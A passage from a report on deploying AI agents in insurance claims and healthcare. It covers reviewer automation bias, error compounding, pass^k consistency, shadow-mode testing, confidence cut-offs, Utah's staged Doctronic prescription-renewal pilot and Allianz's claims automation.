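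The burst hose claim shows how this could happen in insurance. The plumber's invoice is dated 03/04/26, which the agent read as 4 March. If the screen displays the invoice beside that reading, the invoice appears to confirm the error. The reviewer also needs to see the policyholder's message of 3 April, which contradicts the agent's reading. Software should therefore display the evidence against a recommendation as prominently as the evidence for it.

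*Trusting the Tool* says explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase it. *AI Consilium* cites another experiment in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased advice. Reviewers also have to read the evidence they are given. Some physicians did not read the summaries from Google's AMIE, while others edited g-AMIE's notes (see "Taking a patient's history").

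A warning from other models is one of the few remedies supported by a randomised trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also received a general reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating for each case, shown as a number and a traffic light, which averaged the verdicts of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

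The trial can't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the traffic light. A green light could also make reviewers more likely to miss a mistake that all the models share.

An insurer can measure the share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in the queue. That share is c in the earlier formula for when a review pays for itself. If adjusters caught only a third of errors, as the physicians in Biro's study did, the break-even claim would rise from about £1,040 to £2,500. A small test gives only a rough figure. If reviewers catch 28 of 40 planted errors, the measured rate is 70%, plus or minus about 14 points. With 200 planted errors, the margin is about 6 points.

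The planted cases need to include misapplied exclusions as well as wrong digits, because people catch the two at different rates. Software must also withdraw these cases before anyone receives a payment or a letter. Planting errors may not make reviewers more alert. Beck and colleagues showed some participants three wrong suggestions at the start and others three right ones, and the two groups did equally well on the remaining tables.

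The random sample of approved cases that level 3 requires should go into the ordinary queue unmarked, or reviewers may learn that sampled cases are usually fine. Checking 2% of the 8,000 daily approvals adds 160 cases and 16 hours of review a day. Forty planted errors add another four hours, bringing the daily total to 220 hours, which requires 32 reviewers instead of 29.

Sampling also tests whether people decide hard cases better than the agent does, which is the assumption behind escalating them. *Rise of the Machines* compared human and algorithmic underwriting in a randomised experiment on car loans. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but the human underwriters did much worse on riskier and more complex ones, which are the kind an agent would escalate. The algorithm was not a language-model agent, and lenders can observe defaults more easily than insurers can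 observe wrong refusals. Still, an insurer should compare its reviewers' results on simple and complex cases before assuming that escalation improves decisions.

Rejecting a recommendation should take no more work than accepting it. Half of Beck and colleagues' participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's figure. The extra work led them to reject fewer figures and miss more errors than the other participants. They also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). If an adjuster must write a paragraph to overturn a refusal but can confirm one with a click, the adjuster is likewise more likely to let a wrong refusal stand. The insurer could require one written reason for either choice.

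Managers should not penalise overrides through speed targets or performance reviews either. The experiment did not test penalties, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. Rewards may do little. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect, perhaps because it was so small. Participants sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts, which is a reason not to staff the review team only with volunteers from the AI project.

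People can ignore advice that is right, so a high override rate doesn't prove that review is good. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, so the predictions brought no improvement on average. An insurer that set a minimum override rate would encourage staff to reverse correct decisions. A better way to judge reviewers is to test them on cases with known answers, including some that the agent got right.

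### When the person acts and the AI checks

A person can also do the work while the AI checks it for mistakes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, provide most of the care there. As an officer typed up a consultation, GPT-4o read the record and displayed green for no issues, yellow for minor ones or red for critical ones, along with advice that the officer could ignore.

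The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers rather than clinics, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They telephoned patients after 3 and 14 days. Treatment failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officer had AI help and 2.0% of those whose officer did not.

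After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, however, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the AI group. The direction probably changed because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 585 control patients and 90 in the AI group, while another had 401 control patients and 1,088 in the AI group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is compatible with a useful reduction in failures, no effect or a slight increase. The researchers estimated a plausible range of 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients.

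The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a modest one, because the researchers designed it to detect a halving of failures from 2% to 1%. It found no safety signal, and reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the AI. This doesn't prove the AI is safe, because detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

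The AI seemed to improve the written record. Experts who rated 2,000 consultations were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group, with odds about 1.7 times as high. Officers could copy suggestions into their notes, so some of this improvement may be the AI's own wording.

Responses to red alerts suggest that this arrangement achieves little if officers disregard good advice. Experts who examined 1,000 of these alerts judged the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts considered their response clinically unjustified in 716. The trial added no incentive or requirement to act on an alert.

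This evidence doesn't test whether a person can catch an agent's errors, or whether an agent could treat patients alone. It also comes from urban clinics that already had regular audits and peer review, so a checker might help more where care is worse. A newer model than GPT-4o might give better advice, but officers could disregard that advice too.

This arrangement makes the insurer's decisions safer but gives up most of the labour saving. Handling all 10,000 daily cases at six minutes each would take 143 people. But under an approve-only rule, people already decide the 2,000 escalated cases, and the agent could check their refusals before the letters go out. If it finds that the adjuster overlooked a document or cited an exclusion that isn't in the policy, a second adjuster should look at the claim. Because the agent could object only to refusals, a false alarm would take up a few minutes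 of staff time but could not turn an approval into a denial.

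## Testing before launch and widening autonomy in stages

Reviewers miss some of an agent's errors, so a deployer needs to know how often the agent is wrong before letting it decide cases alone. Tests of single steps tend to underestimate this error rate.

### How errors add up over a case

Suppose a claim goes through seven steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If errors at different steps are independent, the share of claims with no error anywhere is

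0.99⁷ ≈ 93.2%

About 680 claims in every 10,000 then contain a mistake. Now suppose that a check after each step catches and corrects 80% of the errors. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the share of clean claims rises to

0.998⁷ ≈ 98.6%

That leaves about 140 flawed claims in 10,000.

Errors in real claims are rarely independent. A smudged invoice can cause errors at several steps, so errors tend to cluster in the difficult claims. This makes the first figure slightly pessimistic, since the share of clean claims could be as high as 99% if every error fell in the same few claims. But each flawed claim would then contain more errors, as the misread date in the burst hose example showed.

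The second figure is more likely to be too optimistic. If the checking model misreads dates in the same way as the agent, it will pass the agent's date errors. If shared weaknesses like this cut the catch rate from 80% to 40%, the share of clean claims drops to 95.9% and the number of flawed claims roughly triples. An insurer should therefore test whole claims from start to finish and treat the multiplication only as a rough forecast.

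### Succeeding every time

An agent can also handle a case correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced a measure of this, called pass^k, in *τ-bench*, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for shops and airlines. It is the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. If an agent makes n attempts and succeeds on c of them, the estimate for that task is

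pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. The benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in consistency. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest will complete 90% of tasks correctly on all eight of eight attempts. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task will do so for only 43%. The first is easier to manage because the insurer can find out which kinds of claim it fails on and send those to a person. The second could give different answers to two neighbours with identical losses.

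In the original tests GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 in the retail tasks was below 25%. Average scores have since risen a great deal, and in August 2025 OpenAI reported 96.7% for GPT-5 on the telecoms tasks of a successor benchmark. If every task had that chance of success, the agent would still succeed in all eight attempts at a task only 76% of the time. Small models, which an insurer might run on its own machines to protect data, score lower. Those that Sankar and colleagues tested in 2026 completed about 73% of similar tasks without a guard.

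Clinical agents have been better at looking up information in patient records than at changing those records. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 300 tasks in a simulated hospital records system. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded on 85% of the tasks that only required looking something up, but on 54% of those that required changing the record, such as ordering a test. The model is old now, so the gap matters more than the percentages. A clinic should score the two kinds of task separately.

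Evidence from insurance is thinner. Singh and Bhowmick's underwriting prototype got 14 of 20 invented submissions right, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. An insurer can learn more by testing the agent on its own files, for example by running 200 closed claims through it eight times each.

AI agents are also less reliable on longer tasks. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, estimates how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For Claude Opus 4.5, it estimated 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, less than a tenth as long. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the limit for 90% success would be about seven minutes.

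METR published those two estimates in November 2025. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) raised the 50% figure to 320 minutes with a revised set of tasks, and newer models have gone well past that. The tasks are mostly software work, so the minutes don't apply to claims. The gap between the two thresholds still matters to insurers, because an agent that pays claims alone has to be right far more than 80% of the time.

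### How many clean cases are enough

A pilot that finds no errors does not prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time is close to

p = 3 / n

If a system makes no errors in 100 test cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 3%. A study the size of Google's AMIE trial, which had 100 supervised conversations (see "Taking a patient's history"), therefore could not rule out a dangerous mistake in one conversation in 33, even if it found no such mistakes. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases if there are no errors, about 4,750 if there is one, and about 6,300 if there are two.

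The rule assumes that whoever checks the cases notices every error. If checkers catch only 70%, the bound becomes 3 / (0.7 × n), and the number of cases needed rises from 3,000 to nearly 4,300. The rule also assumes that the sample resembles future work. Three thousand claims from the week after a storm are too similar to count as 3,000 separate tests.

Rare types of claim need separate samples. If only 60 of the 3,000 claims involve burst pipes, finding no errors in those 60 is still consistent with a 5% error rate on burst pipes. A sample of honest claims also can't show what happens when fraudsters probe the system, so a team has to attack it deliberately before launch.

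### Shadow mode

The usual way to collect so many cases is to run the agent in shadow mode, where it works on live cases while people still make the decisions, and then compare the two. The agent reads each new claim, works through every step and records what it would have done. It has no tools for paying claims, writing to customers or changing records. The adjuster decides the claim without seeing the agent's answer, because her agreement would otherwise prove little.

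How often the agent matches the adjuster is an imperfect measure of its accuracy, because adjusters also make mistakes. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes-or-no claims, the adjusters get 60 wrong and the agent gets 50 wrong, including 20 that both get wrong. The agent then matches the adjusters on 930 claims, although it decides 950 correctly.

| | Claims | Who is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adjuster and agent disagree | 40 | The adjuster |
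| Adjuster and agent disagree | 30 | The agent |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 20 | Both |
| Both are right | 910 | Nobody |

If the insurer treats its adjusters' decisions as correct, the agent appears to have a 7% error rate. Its true error rate was 5%, lower than the adjusters' own. Tuning the agent to match the adjusters would teach it their 60 mistakes. For example, if adjusters have been refusing valid claims for water damage, the agent will learn to refuse them too, and its measured error rate will fall.

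Many teams would have a senior adjuster review the 70 disagreements. That is better, but it finds only 30 of the agent's errors, for an error rate of 3%, and misses the 20 among the 930 claims on which everyone agreed. The senior adjuster therefore also has to review a random sample of those 930 claims, working from the original documents and without knowing who decided what. Sometimes the policy wording supports either answer, and the insurer should count those claims separately instead of marking the decisions right or wrong.

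Shadow mode leaves some things untested. The agent never gets a reply to the questions it would have asked the policyholder, and nobody has yet tried to exploit it. The insurer also never learns what a claimant could have proved by appealing the agent's refusal. These gaps are the reason to release the agent in small stages afterwards, starting with low payment limits.

### Choosing a confidence cut-off

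Results from shadow mode also show which cases the agent should handle alone. Most systems attach a confidence score to each decision, and the deployer picks a cut-off below which the case goes to a person. A lower cut-off automates more cases and lets through more errors. This table uses invented figures for an insurer that has checked 10,000 proposed payments against careful expert review. It excludes refusals because they go to a person under the approve-only rule, whatever their score.

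| Cut-off | Share automated | Error rate among automated payments | Wrong payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 30% | 0.2% | 6 |
| 0.95 | 54% | 0.5% | 27 |
| 0.90 | 70% | 1.0% | 70 |
| 0.80 | 85% | 2.0% | 170 |
| None | 100% | 4.0% | 400 |

A cut-off of 0.80 automates 85% of payments, and 2% of those are wrong. That 2% is an average over all automated payments, and the error rate is higher among those added by the last step in the table. Lowering the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.80 adds 1,500 payments and 100 errors, so 6.7% of the added payments are wrong.

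The insurer can choose the cutoff score for automation with the earlier formula, which assumes that a review costs £25 and catches 80% of errors. Among payments that score between 0.80 and 0.90, 6.7% are wrong, so a review pays for itself on claims above 25 / (0.067 × 0.8), or about £470. Between 0.90 and 0.95, 2.7% are wrong, and the break-even claim rises to about £1,160. If the typical claim is £900, the insurer should automate payments that score 0.90 or higher and review the rest. Using the 2% average error rate for all payments would give a break-even of about £1,560, and the insurer would automate payments below 0.90 that should be reviewed.

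Six errors are too few to give a reliable error rate for the top row, and the true rate could plausibly be twice as high or a third as high. The insurer should also confirm its chosen cut-off on fresh cases, because the best-looking row in any table looks good partly by chance. Different types of claim, such as burst pipes and stolen bicycles, may need different cut-offs. The insurer should be especially wary of scores that the model produces by rating its own certainty.

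### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has published more about a staged release than most organizations that deploy AI. The release covers prescription renewals rather than insurance or medical intake, but it raises the same questions. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic, a telehealth company whose AI system renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the agreement in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

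The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of about 190. It may not start a drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. A patient proves her identity and photographs the label or the bottle. The system compares this information with Surescripts, an electronic record of dispensed prescriptions, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. It sends the case to a physician if the information conflicts or the case is clinically complex, and the patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

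| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| Three | All later ones | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Phase One is level 2 in this report's terms because a physician decides every case. Phase Two is already level 3. A physician may be able to correct a mistake there, but by then the patient may have started taking the tablets.

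Some press accounts give numbers that differ from the agreement's. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that physicians check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would be a much stricter test than the agreement's 250 patients in all. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes Phase Two as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires review of every case.

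If the first 250 patients pass without a harmful error, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the 3/n rule, and an error-free run through all 1,250 would lower that bound to 0.24%. With 190 drugs, 250 patients average little more than one per drug. The early phases can therefore reveal common faults, such as a badly worded question about side effects, but they provide almost no evidence about any single drug.

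#### What allows the next phase

The agreement lists three measures for Phase One: the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and whether the prescription reaches the pharmacy. It sets no pass mark for any of them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (April 2026) says that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before Phase Two begins, but it doesn't give a number either. The state can therefore consider factors that no single figure captures, but nobody outside can tell whether the system has passed, and a regulator under pressure to move on has no fixed threshold to cite.

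Utah has not rushed the Doctronic pilot. It was still in Phase One about three months after launch, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, and Fierce Healthcare reported the same at seven months. It was therefore premature then to describe the system as renewing prescriptions without a doctor.

#### The published results

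On its page, the state reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk from none to "minor-to-moderate" in cases where the AI and a physician had disagreed. An outside team attacked the system and found possible weaknesses, which the state thought were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence about the benefits.

A state data sheet covering the first five months followed in May. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report the same main figures from it. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician accepted the renewal in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended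 it. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of those referrals overcautious.

Out of 1,000 requests, 720 led to a recommendation to renew. One physician questioned about 65 of those recommendations, and a second physician also questioned about 22 of those 65. About 87 patients went to a physician who thought the referral was unnecessary.

The 97% is the weaker of the two agreement figures. A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The physicians also judged the renewals on the information that the AI had gathered, so they could not easily spot a symptom that it hadn't asked about. They worked for Doctronic, and they saw the AI's recommendation before deciding for themselves, which makes automation bias more likely. The state has since begun an independent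 review, according to Fierce Healthcare.

Even 91% is well below the 99.2% in Doctronic's application. That figure came from the company's own comparison of the AI's treatment plans with clinicians' in 500 urgent-care visits. In the same visits, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time. Agreement in urgent care is poor evidence of how well the AI handles renewals, which are a different task.

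One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more, given how many escalations were overcautious. The state's data sheet, quoted by TechTarget, described overcaution as welcome in a new system and said "we aren't rushing" to reduce it. The state's approach seems right, because tuning would change the system and the 91% figure would no longer describe it.

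#### The medical objections

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a physician checks the dose, looks for side effects and asks whether the drug still works. Without these checks, it said, patients may stay on the wrong treatment for years. The Department of Commerce refused to suspend the pilot, saying that a physician was reviewing every renewal. That answers the board's objection to Phase One, but not to Phases Two and Three.

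The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, wrote in June about the later phases that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence on missed problems, wrong refusals and effects on underserved groups before any renewal goes out without a physician's approval. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises a commentary by the health law scholar Michelle Mello, who thought the pilot deserved "thoughtful analysis" rather than dismissal but noted how little anyone knew about the system's performance.

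Missing records are the most concrete worry, because Surescripts shows what a pharmacy dispensed but not whether a patient's kidneys have since got worse. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered requiring access to each patient's health record but recommended only encouraging it. It justifies this by comparison with ordinary practice, in which covering doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review and pharmacists may already give emergency refills from dispensing data. About 22% of Utah adults also have no primary care provider, and someone who can't get a renewal may stop taking the drug.

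That comparison is persuasive, although the memorandum concedes that past test results matter most in long-term illness. Its argument that the list already leaves out the drugs for which records matter most is weaker. Its own examples of useful test results include kidney function for people on metformin and thyroid tests, and both metformin and the thyroid drug levothyroxine are on the list.

The same memorandum proposed tightening the pilot while it was running by removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and requiring the AI to ask about bleeding before each renewal of three drugs that prevent blood clots. Any positive answer would go to a physician. The office also wanted Doctronic to drop a clause in its terms of service stating that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*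 (2026) reports that the state had taken two drugs off the list by November.

Utah applied some of these lessons to three more pilots in October. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that outside evaluators are now part of the programme. One of the new companies, Nolla Health, lets an AI prescribe eight acne creams and gels. A physician approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, reviews those for the next 400 weekly, and then checks at least 10% each month. Nolla met the licensing board before launch, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. The samples are smaller than Doctronic's, but a wrong acne cream would also do less harm. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (Holland & Knight, 2026) describes a second renewal service, August AI, that also starts with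 advance review by a licensed prescriber. According to HealthDay, August AI needs the regulators' written approval before it reduces human oversight.

### When to take autonomy back

Before launch, a deployer should write down what would return the agent to an earlier stage and who can order that return, because once the agent is saving money, people find reasons to wait for more data before restricting it. Utah's office can end Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason, but the agreement names no error rate that would end it automatically.

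A changed model is the simplest trigger for retesting, because nothing has to go wrong first. Shadow mode results apply only to the combination of model, prompt, tools and rules that was tested. If the vendor replaces the model, as happened during the AMIE study, the confidence scores may no longer match the same error rates, and the old cut-off may let through more errors. The insurer should fix the model version in its contract where it can. It should rerun its stored test claims on any new version and put that version through shadow mode again, with a sample large enough to support the limit it will work under. A change to one sentence of a prompt may need only the stored claims.

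Drift occurs when the cases change but the agent stays the same. For example, a hard winter brings more burst pipes, or a chain of garages adopts a new invoice layout. Software can check for drift daily by tracking the mix of claims, the share of missing fields, the average payment and the share of cases escalated. A fall in escalations matters as much as a rise, because the agent may be misreading some cases with high confidence. A change in these measures does not prove an error, so the first response can be to double the random checks for a week.

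Overturned decisions are stronger evidence of a problem. Suppose that reviewers check 1,000 automatic payments a month and normally overturn ten. Chance alone will sometimes produce 13 or 14, but it will produce 18 or more in only about one month in 70, so 18 is a reasonable threshold for cutting the payment limit and looking for a cause. A lower threshold would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms, each of which sends good claims back to the queue.

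The size of the sample determines how quickly physicians find unsafe renewals. Suppose a service like Doctronic's handled 1,000 renewals a month in Phase Three and physicians reviewed 5% of them, or 50. If one renewal in 100 were unsafe, they would find none in six months out of ten. On average, they would take about two and a half months to find the first, and by then about 25 patients would have received an unsafe renewal. A 5% sample is too small for a drug that can cause serious bleeding.

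Appeals and complaints arrive later still, and few people make them, so even a small rise matters, particularly if it comes from one type of claim or one group of customers. Under an approve-only rule, people make the refusals, but the agent may still contribute to a rise in successful appeals because the reviewers read its summaries. Allianz tracks outcomes on dashboards (see "Property, motor and pet claims"), and an insurer could show appeals and overturned decisions on the same screen as speed and cost, so that anyone who sees the savings also sees them.

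After a single serious incident, such as paying a hijacked account or telling a patient with a heart attack to stay at home, the deployer should withdraw the tool involved without waiting for statistics, and keep it withdrawn until someone understands the cause. Staff then search the log for other cases with the same fault. When the agent comes back, it should return to an earlier stage and regain its limits by performing well on new cases, because its old clean record includes a period when the fault was present but unnoticed.

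## Property, motor and pet claims

In July 2025 the German insurance group Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia. Its AI agents handle claims for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. These claims are small, but thousands can arrive after one storm, when claims staff are busy with damaged houses. Nearly all the public information about Nemo comes from Allianz, so the reported speeds and savings are the company's own figures.

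### Project Nemo's seven agents

Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* (November 2025) explains the process through an imagined customer, Laura, who files an online claim for AUD 250 worth of food ruined by a 20-hour power cut in Adelaide. The table lists the tasks Allianz describes, and its last column gives errors that seem possible at each step.

| Agent | What it does with Laura's claim | What could go wrong |
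|---|---|---|
| Planner | Starts the workflow and receives the proposed payout | It could skip a check |
| Cyber | Oversees data security | Laura's data could leak |
| Coverage | Checks that her policy covers food spoiled in severe weather | It could miss an exclusion, or find one that doesn't apply |
| Weather | Confirms that a weather event matches the claim | A storm over Adelaide doesn't prove that her street lost power |
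| Fraud | Looks for signs of fraud | It could flag an honest customer |
| Payout | Works out the amount | It has little way of knowing what was in the fridge |
| Audit | Reviews the process and summarises the other agents' decisions | Its summary could hide another agent's mistake |

The agents finish the summary in less than five minutes. A claims employee then reads it and decides whether to pay. By this account, the checks run without a person, but the payout is at level 2.

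Allianz does not say which of Nemo's seven agents use a language model. According to Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at Allianz Two Use Cases*, the weather agent checks weather databases and the fraud agent uses machine learning to find unusual patterns. If so, Nemo is the usual mixture of agents, predictive models and lookups, and good results for the whole system would not prove that its language models are reliable.

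In March 2026, Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* put the total time for claims under AUD 500 at less than one day, down from about seven. The November account gave the old time as four days or more and the saving as 80%. An 80% cut from seven days would leave 1.4, so the figures probably use different baselines. Either way, the agents need only minutes, so most of the remaining time is spent waiting for a person or a payment. If 3,000 claims arrived after a storm and each review took three minutes, the reviews would take 150 hours, or a day's work for about 21 people.

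The claims are small, which limits the damage from any one mistake. Allianz says 95% of these customers claim AUD 500 or less. But storm claims resemble each other, so the same fault can affect many of them. For example, if the weather agent used data from a station outside the storm's path, it might find no matching event for a whole suburb. Those claims would then go to claims handlers when they were busiest.

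### Who decides a Nemo payout

In November 2025 Allianz stated that "payout decisions are never automated" in Nemo. In March 2026 it said that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers, but it did not mention a person approving payments. The later account may be a shorter description of the same process, or Nemo may have moved to a rule that lets the system approve and pay clear claims by itself but not reject any.

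Allianz's other statements don't settle the question. *The Top 10 Questions and Answers*, which Allianz also published in March, says employees "remain the final decisionmakers". But the same page lists German pet claims with fully automatic payouts, so the phrase can't mean that a person approves every payment. In April, Allianz Australia (2026) announced that Nemo had won an industry award and described the system as "piloted in Australia", with the potential to cut processing times by about 80%. It did not explain who decides the payouts.

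None of these accounts announces a change. The November statement is the only explicit one, so level 2 remains the safer description of Nemo.

Allianz could justify approving claims under AUD 500 automatically, because they are far below the £1,040 at which a review paid for itself in the earlier hypothetical example. But it told customers that a person takes part in the decision, so it should tell them if that changes. It would also need to check a random sample of the automatic payments.

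Allianz says its management dashboards compare the AI's outputs with actual claim outcomes to detect deviations early. This can reveal a sudden change, such as handlers reducing more of the proposed payouts than they did the month before. But it is a poor measure of accuracy, because the outcome partly reflects the AI's recommendation if handlers see it before they decide, and is identical to the output if the system pays clear claims automatically. In either case, the comparison would not reveal a payment for food that never existed. Allianz says staff also check samples of AI outputs, which could catch some of these errors, but it gives no results.

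### German pet claims

Allianz allows more automation (level 3) in its German pet insurance, where it processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025. A customer uploads a vet's invoice, and text-recognition software extracts the details. AI models validate key fields, such as the invoice date and policy number, and compare them with the policy data. If the result is uncertain, the claim goes to a person. Allianz pays simple claims within a few hours, and staff regularly check a sample.

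Little of this pipeline appears to be an agent. It follows a fixed path, and Allianz's description doesn't mention a language model choosing the next step. *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Versicherung* (Oletzky and Delbrück, 2025) traces a development from *Dunkelverarbeitung* ("dark processing", the German term for straight-through processing) to autonomous agents. It uses "discriminative" for AI that interprets existing content and draws conclusions from it, which fits the checks on pet invoices. The 49.7% is therefore good evidence that fixed automation can handle about half of a simple type of claim, but weak evidence about agents.

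Companies have a reason to blur this distinction. *Trust as a Strategy* (Stockheim, 2026) reports that Thomas Sepp, claims chief of Allianz's commercial insurance business, warned journalists about "AI washing", or exaggerating the role of AI in a product.

Allianz appears to give its fixed pipeline more autonomy than its agents. The claims themselves may explain part of this. Under Allianz's pet policy terms, the vet's invoice is the proof of cost, but Laura has no comparable document for the contents of her fridge. Germany also has an official fee schedule for vets, and ordinary code can do the arithmetic in the policy terms. The newest policies pay up to four times the scheduled fee in an emergency, and customers can choose to bear 10% or 20% of each bill, up to a cap (Fiedler, 2026, *Allianz Versicherungs-AG überarbeitet Tierkrankenversicherung und erweitert Tarifstruktur*).

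Other terms need judgment. The same policies waive the waiting period after an accident, so if a dog starts limping in its second week of cover, the claim may depend on whether the dog had an accident. An X-ray invoice may not show that.

Fiedler also gives a second automation figure from Allianz, which can process and pay more than 40% of digitally submitted invoices within a few hours. This is compatible with the 49.7% because the second figure has a time limit and excludes paper claims.

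Allianz does not say whether any of the claims it automates are refused or reduced, for example by deducting €30 for special dog food that the policy excludes. Under an approve-only rule, a person should make that deduction, as with the deduction for the dry cupboard in the burst hose claim.

### Reporting a loss to an agent

An agent can safely do more at first notice of loss, because opening a claim commits the insurer to very little. Allianz says the voice assistant at Allianz Partners, its assistance and travel business, handles roadside assistance calls in several languages and prioritizes urgent ones.

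Parloa's *Allianz Partners elevates CX with agentic AI; measures near-perfect reliability and accuracy* reports 99.3% accuracy in confirming callers' identities, along with near-perfect routing and case creation. Parloa sells the system, and the figures come from user testing, not live calls. At that rate, the system makes seven errors in every 1,000 callers, and each could be a genuine customer who has to try again or an impostor who reaches someone else's claim.

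Motor insurers can also buy a ready-made agent for this step from OutSystems, a software company. According to CIOL, the agent takes the driver's statement, collects photographs and the other party's details, checks the policy and opens the claim. It can order a tow truck while the driver is still reporting the accident. Adjusters decide coverage, liability and payment. CIOL names no insurer that uses the product.

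In this design, the agent can open the claim at level 4 and order the tow at level 3, within a price limit. The driver's statement needs more care because it may later be evidence of who was at fault. If a driver says "I didn't see him until he was beside me" and the agent records "driver did not look", the agent has changed the evidence. The insurer should keep the driver's own words and let the driver correct any summary.

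Al Wathba, an insurer in the United Arab Emirates, uses agents to read, classify and route customers' cases, while its staff make every consequential decision. Khaleej Times' *Al Wathba Insurance goes live with agentic AI* (2026), which is partner content, not independent reporting, states that turnaround time has halved and that agents now check the quality of every case, up from a sample of 20–30%. Checking every case is useful only if the agents notice what a human checker would have noticed, and the article gives no evidence that they do. The insurer also plans to use agents to sort first notices of loss, but has not started.

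Allianz's motor claims adjusters in Austria have had an assistant called Insurance Copilot since 2024. They can ask it questions about a case, which Allianz says saves them time, but they still make the decisions. Allianz is also developing agents for motor and health claims with Anthropic, but its announcement gives no results from live claims.

### What the automation figures count

Insurers and vendors publish percentages that look comparable but measure different things:

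| Company | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Allianz, German pet insurance | 49.7% | Claims processed fully automatically in 2025 |
| Allianz Partners, travel insurance | 65% | Claims eligible for automated processing |
| Shift Technology, claims software | 60% | "Overall automation rate" that early customers report |
| Lemonade, home, car and pet insurance | 7% | Cost of handling claims as a share of premiums |

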